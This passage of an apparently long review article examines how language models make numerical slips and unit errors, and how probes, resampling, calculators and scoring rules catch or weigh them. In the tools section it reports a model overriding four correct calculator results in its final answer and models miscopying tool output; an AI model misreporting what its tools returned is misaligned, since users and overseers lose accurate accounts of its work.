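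A better experiment would test several sizes of one model family on facts whose frequency in the training data is known, and on sums of increasing length, with and without reasoning. Until someone does this, we can reasonably say that numerical slips and factual errors respond to different remedies, but not that one shrinks faster than the other as models grow.

### No formula for unit errors

Neither formula covers unit errors. Smith and colleagues tested only scholarly references and say that their formula may not apply to numerical quantities. Raju and Netrapalli used eight tasks, none of which contain units. One of them, list reversal, is close to a test of copying, so their formula may apply to copying errors, but not to magnitude errors such as dropping "in millions".

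A formula for unit errors would need to combine recall with calculation and add a further step, which is applying the conversion factor where it is needed. Suppose that a model knows the factor 99% of the time, applies it 80% of the time, and multiplies correctly 99% of the time. If these chances are independent, the conversion is right 78% of the time:

0.99 × 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.78

Perfect recall and multiplication would raise accuracy only to 80%. The large models in Bui and colleagues' currency test had this weakness. The two formulas describe recall and multiplication, so they would not account for the step that causes most of the errors.

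The evidence on whether larger models handle units better is mixed. In the currency test, writing an explanation first helped the large models more than the small ones. But in Atta-Duncan's test, the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, converted units slightly better than GPT-OSS-20B, which has about five times as many.

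## Are numerical slips easier to detect than false facts?

Numerical slips are easier to detect than false facts when the right inputs are at hand, because anyone can redo a calculation, while checking a fact takes an outside source. This advantage disappears if the model misread a number or its unit, since redoing the calculation with the wrong input gives the same wrong answer. Methods that don't redo the calculation have mixed results. In one small model, probes detected wrong sums more reliably than wrong answers to trivia questions. But models that look for wrong numbers in a text have more trouble with errors that take arithmetic to notice than with wrong facts.

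### Redoing the calculation

If a theatre reports that it sold 147 tickets on Friday and 255 on Saturday, 302 in all, a reader who knows nothing about the theatre can find the mistake by adding the two numbers. If it reports that it has 900 seats when it has 700, the reader has to look the number up to find the mistake.

Recalculation tests only the steps between the inputs and the result. If a model misreads the unit of a patient's creatinine level but does the arithmetic correctly, repeating the calculation with the same inputs will give the same wrong result. Someone has to check the patient's notes, just as they would have to check a false fact against a source. The same is true of a figure copied from the wrong row of a table. These slips are still easier to check than most facts, because the right value is usually in a document that the user supplied.

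Some of the numbers that models write aren't derived from any input. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained a small Mistral model to summarise financial texts and tested it on 240 of them. Before this training, the model made up a currency amount in 5.4% of its summaries. The rate rose to 82.5% after training on about 1,000 examples of financial writing, and to 90.8% after further training on financial questions and calculations. Practice in calculating didn't stop the model from inventing numbers. Some of the invented amounts, such as 3.3 billion dollars, appeared in summaries of unrelated texts.

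Such a summary contains nothing to recalculate, so a reader has to compare it with the source. Li and Liu sort invented claims by how hard they are to find. A program can spot "USD 1.3 billion" by its form alone, but it has to search the source for "growth of 11%". The claim "maintained stable debt levels" contains no number to search for.

### Three cheap checks

A reader who can't redo the whole calculation can still use simpler checks. Suppose a patient takes 147 mg of a drug in the morning and 255 mg in the evening, for a total of 402 mg. The usual daily total is between 200 and 1,000 mg. The table shows how three checks perform on three wrong totals.

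| Wrong total | Slip | Casting out nines | Dimensional analysis | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 mg | Missed carry | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 402 g | Grams for milligrams | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 402 ml | Volume for mass | Missed | Caught | Does not apply |

Casting out nines checks arithmetic by comparing remainders after division by 9. Every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. In 147 + 255, the digits of each number add up to 12, which leaves 3, so the total must leave 3 + 3 = 6. The digits of the correct total, 402, add up to 6, but those of the incorrect total 302 add up to 5.

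Comparing remainders after division by 9 catches any single wrong digit, unless it is a 0 written as a 9 or the reverse. It also catches a single missed carry, which makes a sum too small by a power of ten and so changes the remainder by 1. But it never catches a shifted decimal point, because multiplying by 10 doesn't change the remainder. For example, 402 and 4,020 both leave 6.

For the same reason, the check misses a sum whose only fault is misalignment. In the earlier example, the wrong answer 5,679,006 leaves the same remainder as the correct 679,011. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong sums were close carries and most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments, so casting out nines should catch more of Claude's. But misaligned answers often contain other wrong digits, which the check may catch.

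Using 11 instead of 9 catches most shifts by one or three places, but not by two, because 100 also leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 11. (It would still miss this example, because 555,555 is a multiple of 11.)

Dimensional analysis checks whether an answer has the right kind of unit. Two masses add up to a mass, so a total in millilitres must be wrong. But milligrams and grams both measure mass, so the check misses a thousandfold error such as writing 402 g instead of 402 mg.

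A plausibility range catches that error because 402 g is about 400 times the highest usual total. It can't catch the missed carry, because 302 mg is a normal amount. The range is narrow enough that it would also catch a total ten times too large or too small. Company revenues, however, run from thousands of dollars to hundreds of billions, so a revenue figure missing its "in millions" may still be believable.

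Some slips pass all three checks. If the model swaps two digits and writes 420 mg, the digit sum, the unit and the size all look right.

These checks work less well on false facts. Casting out nines can't test a fact that was not calculated from other numbers, and the other two checks catch only a wrong kind of unit or an unlikely size. Someone who knows only that the Moon is hundreds of thousands of kilometres away would accept the wrong figure of 250,000 km.

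### Signs of an error inside the model

Probes can sometimes find the right answer in a model's activations when its text is wrong, as they did for the larger of two numbers. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, used this to detect wrong sums. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, add three-digit numbers, and read its activations at the equals sign, just before it wrote the answer. They trained some probes to identify the first digit the model was about to write, and others to identify the correct first digit. In the last layers, the better probes of each kind were more than 90% accurate, although the model got about half the problems wrong.

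If the two digits differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake. Most of the researchers' detectors, including one trained directly to separate right answers from wrong ones, were more than 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sun and colleagues think it unlikely that the probes had learned to do the addition themselves, because other probes could read the digits of the two original numbers in layer 5, with 88% to 100% accuracy, while the correct sum became readable only much later. They suggest that the model has noisy information about the right answer and doesn't always make full use of it.

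The detectors also worked on simple word problems. Without retraining, they were about 85% accurate on addition steps that the model had written as equations. The researchers then had the model redo the steps that one detector had flagged, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. The best prompts corrected only 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and spoiled none of the right ones.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. About half of the 685 steps in this test were wrong, so the 22 false alarms are roughly 6% of the correct steps. At that rate, if only 1 step in 100 were wrong, a detector would flag about six correct steps for every real error. The detector also checks only the first digit, so it can miss an error in a later one. The tests did not include units.

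Models are much worse at using this information themselves. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge whether solutions to short word problems were valid. All four could work out the sums with 100% accuracy. They often noticed when a solution contradicted itself, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples."

When the solution repeated the error and gave Jane 16 apples, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged 12.4% of cases correctly. A case counted as correct only if the model rejected the wrong solution and accepted the right one, so guessing would give 25%. The model did worse because it called most of the wrong solutions valid.

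Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads in the lower and middle layers that check whether two numbers match. The model computes the correct sum only in later layers, too late for this check. When they copied activations from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. The detectors that Sun and colleagues built also worked well only in later layers, which is consistent with the correct answer being found there.

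This weakness could matter in longer calculations. A model that mistakenly writes 302 tickets usually uses 302 again in the next line. The two numbers match, so a consistency check doesn't detect the error.

### Are false facts harder to detect from the inside?

The closest comparison with false facts comes from a separate study of the same model, Gemma 2 2B. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the model's answers to trivia questions. Their best probe was 69% accurate, compared with more than 90% for sums.

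They had deliberately made the task harder by adding "True" or "False" to each answer and training the probe to tell whether that word was right. This kept the probe from relying on clues such as the length of the answer. But the stricter design doesn't explain the gap, because the new probe had an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia and a conventional one had 0.77. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding three-digit numbers is a much narrower task than trivia, however, which may be why its errors are easier to learn.

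*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found false facts easier to detect than false sums. The study gave four small models true and false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "37 + 15 = 52". Probes separated true facts from false ones almost perfectly from the early or middle layers onwards. They separated true sums from false ones only in later layers, and sums with two or three operations remained hard to classify. In one version of the test, the AUROC for three operations was only 0.59.

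The two sets of results are compatible because the tests differ. The models had probably learned most of the facts about cities, while Bhandari and colleagues' probes had to detect answers that the model had got wrong, often because it had not learned the relevant fact. Poulis and colleagues also used only linear probes, and when Sun and colleagues tried a plain linear probe, it could barely recover the digits of a sum. The number of steps may matter more than the subject, since probes also did worse on statements that required counting how many of five cities were in Germany.

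A detector trained on facts may not work on calculations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on trivia also worked on questions about birth years and cities and on sums such as 5 plus 2, but were close to chance on school word problems. One possible reason is that a slip in the middle of the working depends on text the model hasn't written yet.

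Other internal methods don't settle the question either. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) found that correct and incorrect arithmetic steps leave different patterns in a map of how a model's components influence one another. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), severe errors were easiest to detect in one numerical task, mathematics (best AUROC 0.92), and hardest in another, counting (0.65), with history in between (0.75).

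### Finding wrong numbers in a text

Detectors that read activations need access to the model's internals, but anyone can ask a model to look for wrong numbers in finished text. Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks*, collected 5,000 passages from sources such as news headlines, scientific papers and Wikipedia. A program copied each passage and changed one number in the copy, either by adding, subtracting or multiplying, or by replacing it with a number from another passage. Models and people then judged whether a given number was wrong.

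The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published results, which use each model's best prompt. The human results cover 600 passages.

| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong numbers found | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 78.3% | 64% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 73.8% | 74% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.6% | 59% | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% | 71% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.0% | 56% | 20% |

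GPT-4 found more of the wrong numbers than people did, and scored lower only because it also flagged about a quarter of the correct ones. In a document with 99 correct numbers and one wrong one, it would flag about 26 of the correct numbers, compared with about 7 for a person. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

Wrong facts were the easiest errors for most of the models to detect. They were worse at finding numbers that conflicted with others in the passage, such as two shares of a profit that add up to more than 100%. They detected these 6 to 12 percentage points less often than other errors that people could recognise. Calculations may still be easier to check, but a model first has to notice that there is something to calculate. The "factual" errors were also the smallest group and concerned well-known numbers, such as the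 year Mozart died. A model may be much worse at finding errors about obscure facts.

The size of the change also mattered. People noticed most numbers that were 1,000 times too large, but had trouble with changes such as adding 1 or doubling. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed a similar pattern. A shifted decimal point in running text is therefore often easier to notice than a wrong last digit, whereas casting out nines catches most wrong digits but misses shifted decimal points. About 30% of the classified errors were too subtle or specialised for people to recognise.

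Tests of factual errors rarely contain slips like these. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) sorted 620 false answers from two collections of model errors. Only one was a digit error, a unit or period error, or a particular kind of Japanese spelling mistake. In HaluEval, one of the two collections, most wrong numbers had as many digits as the right ones. Bhandari and colleagues also used HaluEval questions, but with answers from their own models. A detector can therefore do well on a popular benchmark without being tested on magnitude errors.

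### Asking the same question again

Another way to look for errors is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. This works best if the errors are random. Suppose a model slips in 20% of its attempts, each time with a different wrong result. Five identical wrong answers are then practically impossible, so a slip will show up as a disagreement between the answers.

A skipped conversion is different because it always gives the same wrong number. In the carpenter's problem, that number is 3,630 metres. If the model skips the conversion in 20% of independent attempts, a majority vote among five answers is wrong 6% of the time. If the model skips it in 80% of attempts, the vote is wrong 94% of the time, which is worse than a single answer. The five answers would still disagree in 67% of cases, so disagreement can be a useful warning even when the vote is wrong. If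 the model always skips the conversion, the answers never disagree.

Arithmetic errors can be systematic too. When a model answers without writing out steps, the same question produces essentially the same activations each time, and only the choice of token is random. If the model assigns 95% probability to a wrong digit, most attempts will repeat the error. Writing out the steps in different ways gives the model more chances to reach different results.

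In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied repeated errors in answers to factual questions. They asked each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same meaning. They then tested several detectors, including semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

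| Detector | Errors that varied | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost by definition. It measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning, so when they all agree, a wrong answer can't look more suspicious than a right one. The other methods' lower scores are more informative because those methods don't depend on disagreement.

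A second model helps catch errors that the first one repeats, because different models often repeat different errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues also found that inconsistent errors became much less common in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If numerical slips follow the same pattern, asking the same model again will expose a smaller share of them as models grow, but nobody seems to have tested this.

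Reasoning also makes the remaining errors more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, eight times on each problem. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the 8-billion-parameter model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning raised the match rate for both models on all five benchmarks. One explanation is that reasoning removes many random slips, so misunderstandings make up a larger share of the errors that remain, but Althoubi did not sort the errors by cause.

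Reasoning made errors less common, cutting the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37% to 14%. But it also made the probability that the model gave to its answer a misleading sign of whether the answer was right. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability was associated with right answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

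These benchmarks don't show whether numerical slips or false facts are more repeatable. Wrong answers matched more often on the science and knowledge questions than on most of the mathematics, but those questions were multiple-choice, and four options leave only three possible wrong answers. No published test seems to compare resampling on numerical slips and false facts in the same models.

Changing the question slightly might expose errors that repeating it misses. Atta-Duncan tested this with 9,000 calls to five systems on 120 problems. One method used three wordings of each problem, and another wrote the problem's numbers in three ways, such as decimals, fractions and smaller units. Both methods flagged a problem if the three answers were not all the same.

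Each method had 1,200 chances to raise a flag. Varying the wording produced 15 flags, all false alarms. Varying the number format produced 122, one useful and 121 false alarms. When all three answers agreed, they were always right. Agreement across formats was no more reliable than agreement across wordings, and varying the format raised about eight times as many false alarms. But the problems were so easy that there were almost no errors to find, so the test can't show which method would work better on harder ones.

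The test also started from the format that was easiest for the models. Mistral Small 4 had much more trouble with smaller units, so rewriting a question in them could make a correct original answer look wrong. But if a user's question was in centimetres, rewriting it in metres could reveal a conversion that the model skips every time, which asking the same question again would not.

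## What do calculators and code tools leave unfixed?

Calculators and code tools remove most arithmetic errors, but they can't check whether a model has entered the right number, unit or formula. A model can also skip the tool or report a different answer from the one the tool gave. In tests from 2026, most of the remaining errors were of these kinds.

### The six steps of a tool call

| Step | What happens | What can still go wrong |
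|---|---|---|
| Decision | The model chooses whether to use the tool | An arithmetic error, if it calculates by itself |
| Inputs | The model takes numbers from the source | A copying error, such as using last year's figure |
| Units | The model labels or converts each number | A unit or magnitude error |
| Formula | The model picks a calculator or writes code | A wrong formula, or a sign, rounding or conversion error in the code |
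| Execution | The computer runs the calculation | Very little |
| Answer | The model reports the result | A copying error, a lost unit or a lost minus sign |

A calculation can run perfectly on a value in the wrong unit. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, use the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which estimates how many millilitres of blood a patient's kidneys clear of creatinine per minute. For men, the formula is:

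(140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

One of the patients is an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL, which gives a creatinine clearance of 25.2 mL/min. The table shows what the result would be if his notes used other units and the model passed the numbers on without converting them.

| In the notes | What the code receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
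| 48 kg and 1.4 mg/dL | 48 and 1.4 | 25.2 mL/min |
| Creatinine of 124 µmol/L | 48 and 124 | 0.28 mL/min |
| Weight of 106 pounds | 106 and 1.4 | 41.1 mL/min |

The code runs without an error message each time. A plausibility check would catch 0.28, but 41.1 is a believable value. It also puts the man above 30 mL/min, a common threshold for reducing a drug's dose.

Reading pounds as kilograms normally makes a weight 2.2 times too large, but the result here is only 1.6 times too large, so a reader can no longer identify the cause from the size of the error. The code uses a patient's actual weight if it is below the ideal weight for his height, which is 59.6 kg for this man, and an adjusted weight otherwise. When his weight is misread as 106 kg, it uses the adjusted weight, which is usually the ideal weight plus 40% of the excess.

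### Skipping the tool or changing its answer

When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code in their addition test, its accuracy stayed close to 100% even for 100-digit numbers. The remaining errors occurred when Gemini didn't run code or miscopied the code's output. The researchers don't report how many errors were of each kind.

Addition is an easy case for a tool. Gemini only had to copy two numbers into a script and copy the result back, without converting units or looking up a formula.

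A model may skip a tool because a problem looks easy. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) suggests that a model may multiply small numbers without a tool and get the answer wrong, or avoid calling a tool during a long problem to save space in its input. These are possible explanations, and the study didn't measure how common they are.

A model can also overrule a correct tool. *MetaRigor* (2026) describes one run of a system for reviewing medical studies in which the model called a calculator eight times. The inputs and results were all correct, but the model replaced four of the results in its final answer. In one case, it changed "serious" to "not serious" because it considered only one of the two relevant criteria. These results were labels, not numbers, and eight calls are too few to estimate a rate. But the example shows that a wrong final answer after a correct calculation can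 come from the model redoing the work badly as well as from a copying slip.

Models can also struggle to find the right value in a long tool output. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) compared agents that received a simulation's report directly with agents that received a table of contents and had to look up the lines they wanted. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents that had to look it up gave it as their answer less often.

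### Financial questions

Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *FinVeriQA*, tested models without tools on eight types of financial calculation, such as profit margins and changes in revenue. The models had to reply with only a number. An answer counted as correct if it was within 1% or 0.1 of the true value.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 29 of 100 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72 of 100 |
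| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 49 of 50 |
| Python | 100 of 100 |

Python's perfect score was guaranteed because the answer key also came from Python. It shows that execution is reliable once someone has supplied the right formula and inputs. GPT-5 made one error, giving an average as 24.71 instead of 24.05. With only 50 problems, its true error rate could be as high as about 11%.

The two smaller models often got signs wrong. Mistral-7B turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%. When Ministral 3 8B got the change in an amount wrong, the error was always a missing minus sign, such as 11.30 for −11.30. Code would calculate the sign correctly, but the model would still have to copy it into the answer.

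The researchers also asked Mistral-7B for the current share prices of ten large companies. Its answers were off by 210% on average, and none was within 5% of the real price. When the prompt included the live price, the model repeated all ten correctly. Most of the original errors were probably false facts rather than numerical slips. For example, its prices for Amazon and Alphabet matched those from before the companies split their shares, and these two errors made up more than three-quarters of the 210% average. A calculator would not have helped, because the model lacked the current prices.

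A correct calculation can still give a wrong answer if it uses the wrong data. When asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the full system replied that revenue had risen 7.6% to $7.10 billion. Python had calculated the increase correctly, but from sample data for AMD, another chip company. The system's automatic check passed the answer because every number matched a calculation.

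### Wrong inputs and faulty code

Medical questions test more of the six steps, because the model has to find the inputs in a patient's notes. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a Python program for each of the 55 calculators in a corrected version of MedCalc-Bench. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then extracted the inputs, and the program calculated the answer. The system got 86.7% of 1,100 questions right, compared with 69.5% for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to answer directly. Zhong and colleagues also cite a separate test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.2% by writing and running its own code.

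Zhong and colleagues traced 80 of the system's 146 wrong answers to wrong inputs and 66 to the programs. The split is approximate, because the programs failed on only about 56 questions when the researchers gave them perfect inputs.

Qwen3-8B extracted 97.5% of the individual inputs correctly, but the calculators need six inputs on average. If errors were independent, about 14% of patients would have at least one wrong input. Some inputs were also hard to find. One patient's notes didn't mention high cholesterol but listed atorvastatin, a drug that treats it. The model missed the connection, so the patient's heart risk score came out as 4 instead of 5.

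One program meant to convert a dose of hydrocortisone into an equivalent dose of dexamethasone looked for "cortisone" first, found it inside "hydrocortisone", and used the conversion factor for the wrong drug. It returned 4.89 mg, while the answer key had 6.03 mg. The key seems to be slightly wrong too. Doctors usually treat 20 mg of hydrocortisone as equivalent to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone, which gives 6.11 mg. Rounding the conversion factor down from 0.0375 to 0.037 gives the key's answer.

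Code helps much less when the model writes the formula from memory. When GPT-5.5 wrote the programs without looking up the rules or correcting them against examples, the system's accuracy was 73.3%, only about four percentage points higher than with no tool. Even the better programs were tested on only eight examples each, and tests this small can easily miss a rare case, such as a particular drug name.

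MedCalc-Bench's own calculators also contained errors. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) lists more than 20, including a molecular weight with two digits swapped (548.66 instead of 584.66) and a unit conversion that multiplied by the conversion factor instead of dividing, which makes a value wrong by the square of the factor. A program repeats such an error for every patient it applies to, so running it again will not reveal the problem.

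Models also make unit errors before they call a tool. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on requests that required a conversion first, such as from pounds to kilograms. Their tool calls were correct significantly less often than when the request already contained the right values. Some conversions were from place names to coordinates, so the drop doesn't measure unit errors alone. The largest drop came when a request left out a value the tool needed, because the models tended to invent one.

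In scientific simulations, a wrong value can go unnoticed for a long time. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher with no experience in the field used GPT and Claude models to simulate the growth of graphene, a form of carbon. Claude Opus 4.6 entered carbon's molar mass as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 0.012, 1,000 times too large. In the GPT version, gas entered the reactor at 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The simulation gave no error message, and the mistake remained for another 13 prompts. This single project doesn't show how common such errors are.

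Code can also run successfully while solving the wrong equations. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 68% of the simulation files that GPT-6 Sol wrote and that ran successfully. These are errors in the formulas rather than the numbers, but a successful run hides both kinds.

Running code can still help with steps other than arithmetic. Yuan and Ramanathan let Claude Fable 5 choose its own steps and run code to extract dark matter limits from papers. In 79% of papers, at least 90% of the compared values were within a factor of two of the reference, versus 43% of papers with a fixed series of steps. The code-running version could check its results against other information in a paper and revise them. But about a fifth of the papers failed this fairly lenient test, and some of the differences may come from errors in the reference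 data.

### Checks that miss errors or add them

A check on a model's numbers can introduce errors of its own. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) examines a phone app that reads photographed prescriptions. A language model listed the medicines, and a fixed rule then replaced each one's frequency and duration with numbers from the prescription's text. The rule was meant to prevent invented numbers, but it searched within 50 characters of a medicine's name, which could include the next line. It changed a five-day course of cetirizine to three days because the line for azithromycin was nearby.

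Across three versions of the app, the rule caused 7 of the 8 dosing errors on correctly named medicines. It also fixed ten numbers and broke one in one version, and fixed five and broke five in another. Its main fault was searching beyond each medicine's own line. In a later version, limiting the search to that line reduced dosing errors from 12 to 3 among 51 correctly named medicines. The tests used 15 invented prescriptions, one person wrote all the handwritten ones, and Jayaraman designed the fix after seeing the errors.

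A check can also fail because it uses the same faulty source as the model. To test this, Rajpurohit and colleagues took passages from company reports and changed one figure in each by 18% or 27%. They asked Mistral-7B five times about each of 60 altered passages. Its majority answer was never right, but its answers agreed with one another about as often as for the original passages.

Checking whether the answer's figure appeared in the altered passage caught 35% of the errors, and checking it against the original caught 77%. The other 23% passed the second check because the wrong figure also appeared somewhere in the original. The 77% is an upper limit for this kind of check, since the researchers knew the original was correct. In real use, someone would have to get the figure separately from a reliable source.

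### Software that keeps numbers and units together

Most programs store 330 centimetres as 330, without the unit. Some software stores the unit too and updates it at every step. If you multiply 330 cm by 11 and ask for metres, it gives 36.3 m, and if you try to add metres to seconds, it produces an error. *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) lists several packages that do this, including Pint and Astropy.units for Python and Unitful.jl for Julia. Boost.Units, for C++, checks the units before the program runs.

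This would prevent both unit errors in the kidney example, as long as the model labelled the inputs correctly. The software would convert 106 pounds to 48.1 kg. It would need creatinine's molar mass to convert 124 µmol/L to mg/dL, because a mole counts molecules and a milligram measures mass. Without the molar mass, it would stop with an error, which is much safer than returning 0.28.

But if the model labels a weight of 106 pounds as 106 kg, the software won't detect the error. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) describes an agent that checks whether the inputs have the units a medical calculator needs and compares them with the patient's notes. The second check could catch this error, because only the notes show that the weight was in pounds.

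Some medical unit conversions also depend on the substance. Wang and colleagues count confusing milliequivalents and millimoles per litre as a unit error. The two are equal for sodium, but one millimole of calcium is two milliequivalents, so the software needs the substance as an input.

Formulas based on clinical data are also hard to check for unit errors. In the Cockcroft–Gault formula, multiplying years by kilograms and dividing by milligrams per decilitre doesn't produce millilitres per minute. The formula works only because its constants were fitted to particular units. A program therefore has to convert the inputs to those units, remove the units, calculate with plain numbers and attach mL/min to the result, so it can't check units during the calculation.

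No published test seems to compare how often language models make unit errors with and without this kind of software. The software can't stop a model from miscopying the result, for example by writing 36.3 cm in its answer when the program returned 36.3 m.

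## How should wrong numbers be weighted by severity?

The weight given to a wrong number should depend on what people will do with it, so no single score suits every use. An error rate counts a slightly wrong price and a thousandfold overdose equally. Scores based on the size of an error distinguish the two, but a larger error isn't always more harmful. Scores based on harm need severity weights, which people can reasonably disagree about.

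### Two models, five scores

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions. Model A gets 50 answers wrong, each 2% too high. Model B gets 5 wrong, but each is too high by a factor of 1,000.

| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 95.0% correct | 99.5% correct | B |
| Within 5% | 100% correct | 99.5% correct | A |
| Mean absolute log error | 0.00043 | 0.015 | A |
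| Expected harm, if a thousandfold error weighs 5 | 50 points | 25 points | B |
| Expected harm, if a thousandfold error weighs 25 | 50 points | 125 points | A |

Exact matching favours B because it counts every wrong answer equally, however large or small the error. Allowing a 5% margin favours A because all 50 of A's errors fall within that margin. Exact matching also marks rounded answers as wrong, which is why rounding made up a third of the errors in Herambourg and colleagues' test of everyday calculations.

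Allowing a wider margin of error lowers error rates more than it changes comparisons, as in Xie and colleagues' financial test. *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, a trial from June 2026, measured the doses people gave during simulated resuscitations of children. With conventional methods, 51.5% of doses were wrong at all and 36.2% were wrong by more than 10%. With a dosing app, the figures were 26.4% and 15.5%. The app cut the error rate by about half under the first rule and somewhat more under the second.

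Mean absolute log error is the average size of the log errors, ignoring their direction and counting correct answers as zero. A 2% error has a log error of 0.0086 and a thousandfold error has one of 3:

Model A: 50 × 0.0086 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00043

Model B: 5 × 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.015

Model A makes ten times as many errors, but Model B's mean log error is about 35 times larger. Average percentage error would be a poor substitute because it depends heavily on whether the wrong answers are too high or too low. B's wrong answers are 1,000 times too high, which gives an average of about 500%. If they were 1,000 times too low, the average would be only 0.5%.

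Expected harm multiplies the rate of each kind of error by its severity weight and adds up the results:

expected harm = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + …

The table gives a 2% error a weight of 1 and shows the points per 1,000 answers. B does worse whenever a thousandfold error weighs more than 10 times as much as a 2% error. This break-even point is useful because readers only have to decide whether the weight is above or below 10, rather than agree on an exact value.

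Log error also has built-in weights, though it may look more neutral. It counts one thousandfold error as much as three tenfold errors or about 350 errors of 2%. Nothing about drug doses or company accounts justifies these proportions. For example, a thousandfold overdose can't be three times as bad as a tenfold overdose that is already fatal.

A few mistakes in the answer key can also distort an average log error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. On 29 of them, the models broadly agreed with one another but differed from the key by a factor of at least 30. The researchers could check four of these answers independently, and the models were right on all four.

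In a test of 1,000 questions, one answer in the key that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 adds 0.003 to the mean log error of a model that answers correctly. That is seven times Model A's whole score. A marking program that misreads scientific notation can inflate the error in the same way.

The Fermi study also groups errors by size, which shows how common extreme errors are, as an average alone would not. Of Qwen2.5-3B's estimates, 25.6% were within a factor of ten, 55.5% were off by more than a factor of 100, and 10.7% were off by more than a factor of 100 million.

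### Checking the unit and the sign

To measure an error, a marking program first has to put the answer and the key in the same unit. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, asked AI agents 500 questions about single figures from company accounts and used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Its instructions have four steps:

1. **Value:** Find the number for the period and unit in the question.
2. **Sign:** Treat parentheses, and words such as "loss" or "outflow", as signs of a negative number.
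3. **Format:** Remove commas and keep the decimal point.
4. **Unit:** Convert between thousands and millions before comparing.

Under these rules, "$1.5 billion" matches "1,500 million" and "1500000 thousand". If the values still differ, the judge describes the mismatch, for example as a "1000x difference" or "opposite sign".

However, the scoring only marks each answer right or wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning got 90.8% of the questions right when it could search a financial database and 19.8% when it could only search the web. Neither figure measures how far off the wrong answers were. But the published data include the expected value, the extracted value and both units, so anyone could calculate the size of the errors without running the models again.

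In the eight setups with database access, 35 of the agents' 501 errors (7%) were sign errors and 213 (43%) came from confusing one period with another. The breakdown has no separate category for errors of scale. A figure from the wrong year may be close to the correct one or far from it, so these causes don't indicate how large the errors were.

Kim and Huang reviewed all 524 answers that the judge had marked wrong in these setups and found 13 that were right. They did not check a sample of the answers marked right. For severe errors, that second check matters more. If the judge overlooks a missing "million", the test counts one of the largest possible errors as a correct answer. (Both researchers work for Daloopa, the company whose database supplied the questions and the answers.)

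### When size misleads

A small error can matter a great deal if it moves a number across a limit. If a lorry weighs 40.4 tonnes and the legal maximum is 40, a model's figure of 39.6 tonnes is only 2% too low, but it makes an illegal load look legal.

Maximum safe doses work the same way. *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, published in 2025, asked chatbots for the largest safe dose of a local anaesthetic in ten cases. The table shows four of their answers.

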